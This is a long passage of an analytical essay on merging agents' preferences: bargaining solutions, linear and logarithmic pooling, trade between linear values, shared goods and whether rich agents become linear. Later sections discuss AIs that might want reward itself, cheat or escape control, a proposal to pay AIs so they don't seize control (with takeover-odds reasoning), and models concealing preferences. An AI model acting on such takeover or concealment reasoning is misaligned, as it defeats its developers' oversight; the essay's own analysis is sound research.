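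Garrabrant extends the defense to the case where the couple never discussed Atlanta or Boston until the job offer had come and then disappeared. He thinks they can reason that they would have agreed on Atlanta, and go there. This is harder to accept, because their choice now depends on how far back they start imagining. If they begin at a time when Alice had the brilliant prospects, fairness favors Boston. Bob, who has already lost the job, must also give up Boston because of a bargain he never made, much as Harsanyi asked Diamond's second patient to accept an imaginary lottery instead of a real one.

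Readers suggested less drastic remedies. One pointed out that if the description of each outcome includes whether the offer came, an ordinary utility function can prefer Atlanta after a failed application and Boston otherwise. Another argued that the couple should go to Boston and Bob should compensate Alice, which would leave both better off. Garrabrant answered that he was assuming efficient compensation was impossible, which is why he had chosen such a large decision.

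The defense also doesn't address Ngo's worry about unforeseen cases. If a couple face a choice that their plan doesn't cover, they can apply the weights the plan implied, which may leave one of them with nothing, or they can compute a new product and risk the money pump.

### Pooling probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study merging agents that act at random. They represent an agent as a list of probabilities for the outcomes it brings about, and define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of that outcome's probability. They chose this measure because developers train language models to maximize the logarithm of the probability of text.

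Suppose there are three ways to spend an afternoon. One agent walks with a probability of 80 percent, reads with 19 percent and swims with 1 percent. The other also walks with 80 percent, but reads with 1 percent and swims with 19 percent. Two rules for merging them, each with equal weights, give different results:

- The linear pool averages the probabilities, so the group walks with 80 percent, reads with 10 percent and swims with 10 percent.
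- The logarithmic pool multiplies the two agents' probabilities for each outcome, after raising each to the power of its agent's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The group walks with about 90 percent, and reads and swims with about 5 percent each.

An agent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own. Here each agent's expected utility is −0.54 on its own, −0.81 under the linear pool and −0.51 under the logarithmic pool. Both gain from the logarithmic pool because it makes their shared favorite more likely and gives almost no probability to any outcome that one of them dislikes.

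Lee and colleagues prove that the linear pool can never benefit one member without hurting another. An agent's gain equals its own entropy (how spread out its distribution is), minus the group's entropy, minus a nonnegative measure of how far the group's distribution is from the agent's. Because the group's distribution is a weighted average of the members' distributions, its entropy is at least the weighted average of theirs. The weighted average of the members' gains is therefore never above zero, so if one member gains, another must lose.

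The linear pool amounts to picking a member at random and letting it decide, which resembles a coin toss before a merger. But the theorem is not an objection to Dai's example, because each member in the theorem compares the group with getting its own way completely, whereas Dai's paperclip and staple AIs compared the toss with a war.

The logarithmic pool also has limits. With only two possible outcomes, two agents with different probabilities cannot both gain from it. If one walks with a probability of 60 percent and the other with 90 percent, the pool walks with about 79 percent, which is better for the first agent and worse for the second. If they have different favorites, both lose. With three or more outcomes, there are groups in which everyone gains, as in the example, but also groups in which no positive weights make everyone gain. A gain for one agent also need not reach the smaller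 agents that make it up, which is a difficulty for Ngo's hope of a theory that applies at every scale.

Multiplying probabilities gives each member a veto, since any outcome that one member gives zero probability also has zero probability for the group. But a minor value with a weight of one millionth has almost no influence unless it gives an outcome zero probability. If it gives an outcome a probability of one billionth, its factor in the product is (10⁻⁹) to the power 10⁻⁶, or about 0.99998, which hardly changes the outcome's probability.

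The logarithmic pool is also closer to Harsanyi's sum than to Nash's product. It adds the members' weighted utilities for each outcome, then draws an outcome at random, with higher sums more likely. An expected-utility maximizer with the same weighted sum would go for a walk every day, which would give each agent a utility of −0.22, even better than under the pool.

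## Trade between linear values and the shape of preferences at large scale

When two linear values share one resource, the merged agent gives all of it to the value with the larger weight. With several kinds of resource, it makes this choice separately for each kind, so a member with a smaller weight can receive some of them.

### Chocolate and vanilla

Alice and George share a cake that has a chocolate part and a vanilla part. Alice values the chocolate at 9 and the vanilla at 1. George values them at 6 and 4, so the whole cake is worth 10 to each of them. Both utilities are linear, so half of either part is worth half as much as the whole part.

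A merged agent that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities gives each part to the person for whom weight times value is higher. For example, Alice values the vanilla part at 1 and the chocolate part at 9, while George values them at 4 and 6. If Alice has a weight of 1, George gets the vanilla once his weight passes 0.25 and the chocolate once it passes 1.5. At any weight between those two, Alice has a utility of 9 and George has 4.

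George could object to that division. If he brought half of each part to the merger, he gave up cake worth 5 to him and got back cake worth 4. If he instead got the vanilla and a third of the chocolate, he and Alice would each have 6, which is more than the 5 each of them brought. Trade can therefore benefit two linear values when they want different things, but not when they divide a single resource that both use equally well. However, the merged agent chooses the division that gives each of them 6 only if George's weight is exactly 1.5, and at that weight it ranks every division of the chocolate equally. The frontier now has two flat stretches instead of one, and they meet where Alice has 9 and George has 4.

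One advantage of a fixed weighted sum is that the agent can divide the chocolate without knowing anything about the vanilla. An agent that maximizes the product of the two utilities can't do this. For the whole cake, the product is largest when George has the vanilla and a sixth of the chocolate, which gives Alice 7.5 and George 5. If the agent divided the two parts separately, it would split each in half and give both people 5. The economist Christopher Chambers showed in 2005 that a rule for dividing land must maximize a sum with fixed weights if it is efficient, gives the same result whether we divide the land whole or parcel by parcel, and ignores people's tastes for land that isn't up for division. If the scales of people's utilities must also make no difference, the rule has to give everything to one person.

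George's weight of 0.25 was enough because he cared four times as much about vanilla as Alice did. With a weight of one millionth, he would get only goods worth more than a million times as much to him as to her. An agent with a tiny weight therefore gets only goods that the other agent hardly values.

Such goods may exist. Suppose a major value counts a billion galaxies equally, while a minor value places nine tenths of its utility on the Milky Way, perhaps for sentimental reasons, and spreads the rest evenly over the others. If both utilities run from 0 to 1, the Milky Way is worth a billionth to the major value and 0.9 to the minor one. The merged agent therefore uses the Milky Way for the minor value at any weight ratio above about 1.1 billionths, and a weight of one millionth is 900 times that. It uses the other galaxies for the major value, because each is worth ten times as much to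 the major value as to the minor one.

### Stars for planets

Two groups can make trades like this without merging. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, considered a race to build the first powerful AI between one group that wants as many happy minds as possible and another that wants paperclips. If both have linear utility, each can treat its chance of winning as a share of everything the winner would control. The first group mostly needs stars, for energy, and the second needs planets, for iron and carbon, so both would gain if the first traded its share of the planets for the second's share of the stars.

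Suppose there are 100 stars and 100 planets. The first group values a star at 9 and a planet at 1, and the paperclip group values them the other way around. With even odds, each expects 500 from the race. If they agree that the first group takes the stars and the paperclip group takes the planets, each gets 900.

Suppose the paperclip group has only a 1 percent chance of winning, which is worth one star and one planet, or 10 units of utility. The other group would give up to nine planets for the star, so a trade can raise the paperclip group's utility to at most 90. A merged agent with fixed weights would instead give the paperclip group all 100 planets if the group's relative weight were above one ninth, and none if it were below. A group with a small claim is therefore safer if it keeps the claim and trades. Its gain from trade is limited by how differently the two sides value the goods,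 so a group that starts with a millionth of the resources will still have only a few millionths after trading.

Tomasik notes in a footnote that the gain disappears if the two goals are completely exclusive and both sides have linear utility. For example, a group that wants only paperclips and a group that wants only staples have nothing to exchange if they need the same materials. But if someone designs a staple with room for a paperclip inside, the staple group can offer to add paperclips in return for more than its share of the metal.

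In a weighted sum, a design that serves both goals can greatly benefit the one with the smaller weight. Suppose a tonne of metal made into staples that also count as paperclips yields 99 percent as many paperclips as a tonne made into paperclips alone. The merged agent then makes the staples if the staple goal has more than 1 percent of the paperclip goal's weight. With a weight of one millionth, the staple goal needs a design that reduces paperclip output by less than a millionth. If engineers find one, the staple goal is almost fully satisfied throughout the universe, despite its linear utility, because its weight decides between designs that are almost equally good for the paperclip goal.

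Tomasik's main example has more room for compromise. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. If total victory is worth 100 to each side and each has an even chance of it, each expects 50. They could agree instead to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, choosing those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik guesses this would be worth about 60 to each side.

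The frontier curves here because ecosystems contain many different things that the two sides value in different proportions. Tomasik illustrates this by setting the ecologists' utility at 100 − u²/100, where u is the welfarists' utility. If the ecologists had an 80 percent chance of winning a fight, the product of the two sides' gains over fighting would be largest at about 34 for the welfarists and 88 for the ecologists. A merged agent would choose that point if the welfarists had 68 percent of the ecologists' weight, though they had only a quarter of the ecologists' chance of winning. At a weight ratio of r, the welfarists get 50 × r, so a millionth of the ecologists' weight would bring them half a millionth of a total victory. Any positive weight gets them something, because their first gains barely reduce the ecologists' utility.

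Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, an essay on cooperation over the resources of space, points out that a compromise design can at most double what each of two equal partners gets, even if it is 99.999 percent ideal for both. A hundredfold gain would require a design nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems.

### Goods that everyone wants a little

The essay describes another kind of trade, in which people give up what only they want for something they all want a little. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", the essay's name for something everyone values, such as civilizations of happy people. They value both linearly, but each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations.

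Acting alone, each person chooses self-simulations and gets a utility of 1. If everyone switches to consensium, there are a million galaxies of it, each worth 0.001 to every person, so each person gets a utility of 1,000.

A merged agent with equal weights makes the same switch. A galaxy of one person's simulations adds 1 to its sum, because only that person benefits. A galaxy of consensium adds 0.001 for each of a million members, or 1,000 in total. In general, the sum weights a private good by one member's weight and a shared good by the combined weights of all the members who want it.

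A second example includes ordinary needs. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and every good costs $1 a unit. A person who spends x dollars on basics such as food and y dollars on self-simulations, in a world with g dollars' worth of consensium, has a utility of

√x + 0.025 × y + 0.000000000005 × g.

| | One person owns everything | 10 billion people act separately | 10 billion people coordinate |
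|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | $400 | $4 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Self-simulations | The rest | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Consensium | Nothing | Nothing | $99 trillion |

People who act separately each spend $400 on basics and the rest on simulations, because beyond $400 another dollar of basics adds less than the 0.025 utility that a dollar of simulations adds. When they coordinate, each dollar a person spends on consensium is matched by everyone else, and the resulting ten billion dollars add 0.05 to each person's utility. Each person then spends $100 on basics and the rest on consensium, and their utility rises from 260 to 505. Since everyone values a dollar of self-simulations five billion times as much as a dollar of consensium, the switch is worthwhile only if more than five billion people coordinate.

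This can greatly benefit a member whose weight is too small to get them any resources. Suppose a person with no galaxy joins the million galaxy owners and has a millionth of the weight that each owner has. The merged agent would devote no resources to that person's simulations, but it would still produce the consensium, and the newcomer would enjoy as much of it as the others do.

However, the newcomer relies on the other members' weight being divided among people with different private wants. If there is only one other member, with a weight of 1, and both value the shared good at 0.001 of their private goods, the newcomer's weight of one millionth raises the shared good's score only from 0.001 to 0.001000001, against 1 for the other member's private good. Even with a million members as light as the newcomer, a unit of the shared good would add only 0.002 to the sum. But if the other member's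 weight were split among a million people with different private wants, each private good would add only a millionth, and the shared good would outscore each of them by a factor of 2,000.

The same arithmetic applies within a single AI. Suppose it consists of a trillion subagents with different private goals, and each also values human survival a billionth as much as its own goal. Human survival then counts a thousand times as much as any one private goal. Humans do better here than if only one subagent cared about them, but this case assumes that nearly all the subagents share that concern, and nobody has shown that they would.

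Shared goods also compete with one another. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values self-simulations at 1, national benefits at 0.01 and consensium at 0.0001. A national project scores 10 million among a billion nationalists, while consensium scores 1 million among all ten billion people, so the nationalists prefer to coordinate with each other. A light member who wants only the most widely shared good may lose out to smaller groups that want other goods more strongly. The most popular good could also be worthless or harmful by the light member's standards.

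Each owner also has an incentive to free-ride. If the other 999,999 owners produce consensium, an owner gets 999.999 from it and can add 1 by keeping their own galaxy for simulations. The total is 1,000.999, compared with 1,000 for taking part. A merged agent that already controls all the galaxies doesn't have this problem, but each owner would prefer to be the only one who didn't merge.

Governments solve the free-rider problem for public goods by taxing people. Forethought initially hoped that advanced AI would let voluntary contracts replace taxes, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. Someone could even alter their own mind to stop wanting the good, then honestly decline to pay. Social pressure works mainly in communities of hundreds or thousands. The essay therefore favors spreading power widely under a government that can tax.

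It also considers evidential cooperation in large worlds. Suppose the universe contains many distant agents who reason much as I do. My decision to fund consensium is then evidence that they will fund it too, even though I can't influence them. If that counts as a reason to act, even a dictator has a reason to fund consensium, and free-riding loses its advantage, because an agent who free-rides should expect the others to do the same. How much this would achieve depends on a contested theory of rational choice and on how closely such agents' decisions match.

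Some preferences don't respond to these gains. People who learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. They act as if they had set aside a fixed fraction of their money for good causes. Two parts of a mind would produce the same behavior if they bargained and maximized the product of their utilities. Making consensium ten billion times cheaper doesn't increase what such people spend on it.

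### Do rich agents become linear?

Most of the large gains above, and the worst outcomes for a member with a small weight, assume linear utility. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a reason to expect linear preferences in a very rich future. As people get richer, they satisfy the wants that are easily met and spend a growing share of their money on the wants that remain.

The utility function with basics and self-simulations shows how fast this happens. If people act separately, someone with $400 spends all of it on basics, someone with $10,000 spends 96 percent on simulations, and someone with $1 million spends 99.96 percent on simulations. Similarly, a merged agent with a logarithmic major value and a linear minor value gave nearly all of a large enough budget to the linear value.

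The essay warns against concluding that rich people will become altruists. Most self-interested wants are quickly satisfied, but some aren't. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000, or want as many copies of themselves as possible. Others might collect galaxies, or want more shrines to themselves than a rival has. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would give them $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away around $50 billion, or about 6 percent of that. This is weak evidence about people with galaxies, but it suggests that wealth alone doesn't change what people spend money on.

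Selection could also favor linear preferences. People who care as much about the distant future as about the present save more, so their share of wealth grows. People with concave utility may also prefer a safe holding near the Earth to a larger, riskier claim on distant galaxies, and people with linear utility will gladly trade with them. But this selection takes time, and it may come too late if people divide up space early.

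Forethought concludes that trade between groups becomes much harder once their remaining wants are linear and none of them discounts the future. Each group will want its own most efficient use of matter and energy, and a single design is unlikely to nearly maximize two such uses at once. Similar groups may find trade hardest. Two people who both care about worship but serve different gods can't build one temple that suits both, but either might trade well with someone who cares mainly about the environment.

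Some trades would remain. Groups may want different kinds of star system, and some may prefer to live near home. An impatient group can have more resources now in return for fewer later. A group that wants a pleasant, familiar utopia might be satisfied with the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to people who want as much well-being as possible. This last kind of trade works because at least one side can get nearly everything it wants from a small fraction of the total.

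The timing of a bargain therefore matters. With the utility function above, someone who has nothing gains 20 units of utility from the first $400 and would need another $800 to gain 20 more. People who bargain while they are poor can each get much of what they want from a modest amount. If they wait until everyone's basic wants are met, they will have only their linear wants left to bargain over, which no modest amount can satisfy.

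Bargaining also exposes people to threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless a person who does care hands over resources. The person who cares loses whether or not the threat works. Once the parties merge into one agent with fixed weights, they can no longer threaten each other, although threats made before the merger could still affect the weights.

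### The people who already exist

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) shows that many theories of value that are not linear in the number of good lives behave as though they were linear when a choice leaves most of the world's population unaffected. In such cases, an agent that held one of these theories may be no easier to satisfy than an agent with linear values.

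The clearest case is average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1, nobody else has ever lived, and we can either raise them all to 2 or add a trillion new people with a welfare of 1.5. Average utilitarianism ranks raising the existing people higher, because the average is then 2, whereas adding any number of people at 1.5 would leave it below 1.5.

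If there is also a background population of more than about 3.4 billion people, whom neither option affects and whose average welfare is 0, the theory prefers to add the trillion new people. When the background is very large, the population is about the same size under either option, so the average depends almost entirely on the total welfare that each option contributes. If the background's average is some other number c, each new person counts for their welfare minus c, as in critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up these differences.

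Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other theories, including theories that give extra weight to equality. One exception is a theory that gives each person less weight the better off they are relative to others, with weights that shrink toward zero. Against a large background population, this theory doesn't become a sum, and it gives almost absolute priority to the worst-off people whom the choice affects. On this theory, adding people with excellent lives can also be bad if enough people already have slightly better ones.

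Whether real background populations are large enough depends on who counts. About 100 billion humans have ever lived. If all mammals count, the total is about 6.6 × 10¹⁷, assuming that at least 100 billion have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out and that their average lifespan is ten years. If all vertebrates count, a cautious estimate is 5 × 10²⁰.

But the result says "large enough" for a given pair of options, and the background needed grows with the size of the choice. More consequential choices also leave fewer people unaffected. To see what this means for dividing the universe, suppose the background contains Z beings with an average welfare of 0, and a merged agent can create n people with a welfare of 1.5. The average is then

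1.5 × n/(n + Z).

This rises almost linearly while n is much smaller than Z, reaches half its maximum at n = Z, and then flattens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that our descendants could support 10³² lives of a century each. With a background of 5 × 10²⁰, an average utilitarian is almost completely satisfied long before n reaches 10³².

Suppose such an average utilitarian is the major value, and a linear minor value has a millionth of its weight. Both utilities run from 0 to 1, and every life takes the same amount of resources. The weighted sum is then largest when 0.2 percent of the resources go to the major value, creating about 2 × 10²⁹ lives, and the other 99.8 percent go to the minor value. If the background instead contains 10⁴⁰ beings, perhaps because there are many alien civilizations, the major value is practically linear over the whole range and the minor value gets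 nothing. The minor value's share could therefore depend on how many aliens there are. Tarsney and Thomas think a much larger background of this kind is possible but don't try to settle the question.

An average utilitarian could refuse to count beings whom no present choice can affect, which would remove most of the background population. Tarsney and Thomas answer that this person would then sometimes have to make the world as a whole worse to improve its future. Two people who held the same theory at different times could also work against each other, because each would count a different part of history. Tarsney and Thomas add that even the restricted count leaves a sizable background population, since most present choices barely affect the wild animals of the next century.

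### Coherent agents with modest wants

These arguments make linear preferences plausible for some agents, but coherence does not require them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions don't restrict the shape of a utility function or what it measures, so an agent can maximize expected utility without wanting unlimited resources. Writers on AI safety have sometimes overlooked this when arguing that useful AIs will avoid being exploited, will therefore maximize expected utility, and will therefore want unlimited resources.

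A utility function can assign value to actions as well as to states of the world. A robot that always twitches maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else. Useful programs can also have utility functions like this. Suppose one trading program maximizes only profit. A second program could have a utility function that gives 1 to making the same trade as the first when that trade is legal, and to making no trade when it isn't. The second program is as coherent as the first, but its utility function places no value on money. Similarly, a chess program that considers only legal moves plays far better than any human and has never tried to acquire more computers.

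Even an AI with a modest goal can want more resources. If it cares only about keeping one house standing, it can always make the house a little safer by acquiring more power. In an uncertain world, the utility of a satiable goal can therefore keep rising with resources, but it still approaches a ceiling because the chance that the house stands can't exceed 1. If each extra unit of resources closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, the major value has the exponential shape from the comparison of one-resource cases, and most of a vast budget adds almost nothing to its utility. A minor value inside the same agent could then have that part of the budget. A separate agent couldn't count on getting it, since the AI might still take the resources for a minuscule gain in safety.

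The more important dispute is about which agents people will build, which is not a mathematical question. It is easier to train an AI on results than on the propriety of its actions, because profits can be measured daily while courts take years to rule. One remedy is to train an unrestricted agent first and then train a second to imitate it within limits, which might roughly double the cost. Companies have commercial reasons to prefer the limited agent, since people don't want an AI that would risk all their data for a small gain. These reasons weaken as AIs become more capable and people give them broader tasks, or if AIs that design their successors drop restrictions they regard as foreign to their goals.

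### Satisfying an AI's cheap wants

If some AIs have satiable wants, their developers could satisfy those wants. A 2026 proposal recommends this for unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy, such as wanting a high score on each task. Developers train AIs by adjusting them according to a numerical reward, and some AIs may come to want the reward itself. Such an AI might cheat or escape control to get it.

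Suppose tests show that an AI wouldn't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1 percent chance of 0. The developers promise it a reward of 1 after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. To keep the promise, they can compute the training update the reward would cause without applying it to the AI they use, provided the AI doesn't mind.

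Whether rewarding an AI can keep it from seizing control depends on the shape of its utility. An AI that cares only about the developers' reward, and is 90 percent confident they will keep providing it, has reason to seize control only if it thinks its chance of success is about 90 percent or more. An AI with linear utility that would gain a million times what the developers can offer would try at a chance of about one in a million.

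The proposal has a weakness that follows from the same mathematics as rich people's spending. If an AI's preferences are 90 percent modest and 10 percent ambitious, satisfying the modest ones leaves the ambitious ones to guide most of what it does next. It would still try not to get caught and lose its reward, but otherwise it would act much like a fully ambitious AI. Developers therefore need to know that the AI has no worse preferences besides the modest ones, which is harder than finding the modest ones. By the proposal's own account, a satisfied AI might also become lazy, and the method can't be relied on once AIs are vastly more powerful than people.

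Finding out what an AI wants is already difficult. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a choice between payments in each of two conversations. It mostly denied having preferences of its own, chose reluctantly in one conversation and refused both options in the other. Two conversations are weak evidence, and an AI that expects developers to disapprove of what it wants has a reason to deny wanting it.

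### What tests of language models measure

In *Utility Engineering* (NeurIPS 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to work out the preferences of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models from large numbers of choices. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug, receiving $5,000, or physicists discovering a new particle. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, made it answer A or B, and asked each question 20 times, ten in each order.

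They then fitted a utility to every outcome, treating it as an average with random variation around it, and checked whether these utilities predicted choices they held back. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted 92 percent of these choices correctly, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered at random. The utilities fitted more capable models better, and the largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A less than 1 percent of the time.

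The team also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The more capable the model, the closer its utility for a lottery was to the average of its utilities for the possible results. This is evidence that the models' stated choices follow something like the independence axiom. The researchers also measured the rates at which models would trade one good for another, including the lives of people from different countries, and found biases they considered worrying.

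These results concern coherence, which is compatible with a utility function of any shape. To learn the shape, one would ask the model to choose between a certain sum and an even chance of a larger one. A model with linear utility in money should accept the gamble only if the prize is at least twice the certain sum, and a model with square-root utility only if it is at least four times as large. If the certain sum already brings the model to a cap on its utility, no prize should be large enough. Repeating the question at scales from a few dollars to trillions would trace out the curve.

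Even then the answers would be hard to interpret. A forced choice leaves no room for indifference, and it isn't clear what receiving $5,000 means to a system with no bank account. A model's stated preferences may also differ from what it would do with real resources. These answers are also easy to change. When Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

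Choices at small stakes can also fail to reveal the part of a preference that matters most at large stakes. Someone with the utility function for basics and self-simulations, and no way to coordinate with others, would treat every gamble over totals below $400 as a person with pure square-root utility would. This is because their linear want for simulations affects no choice until they have more than $400 to spend.
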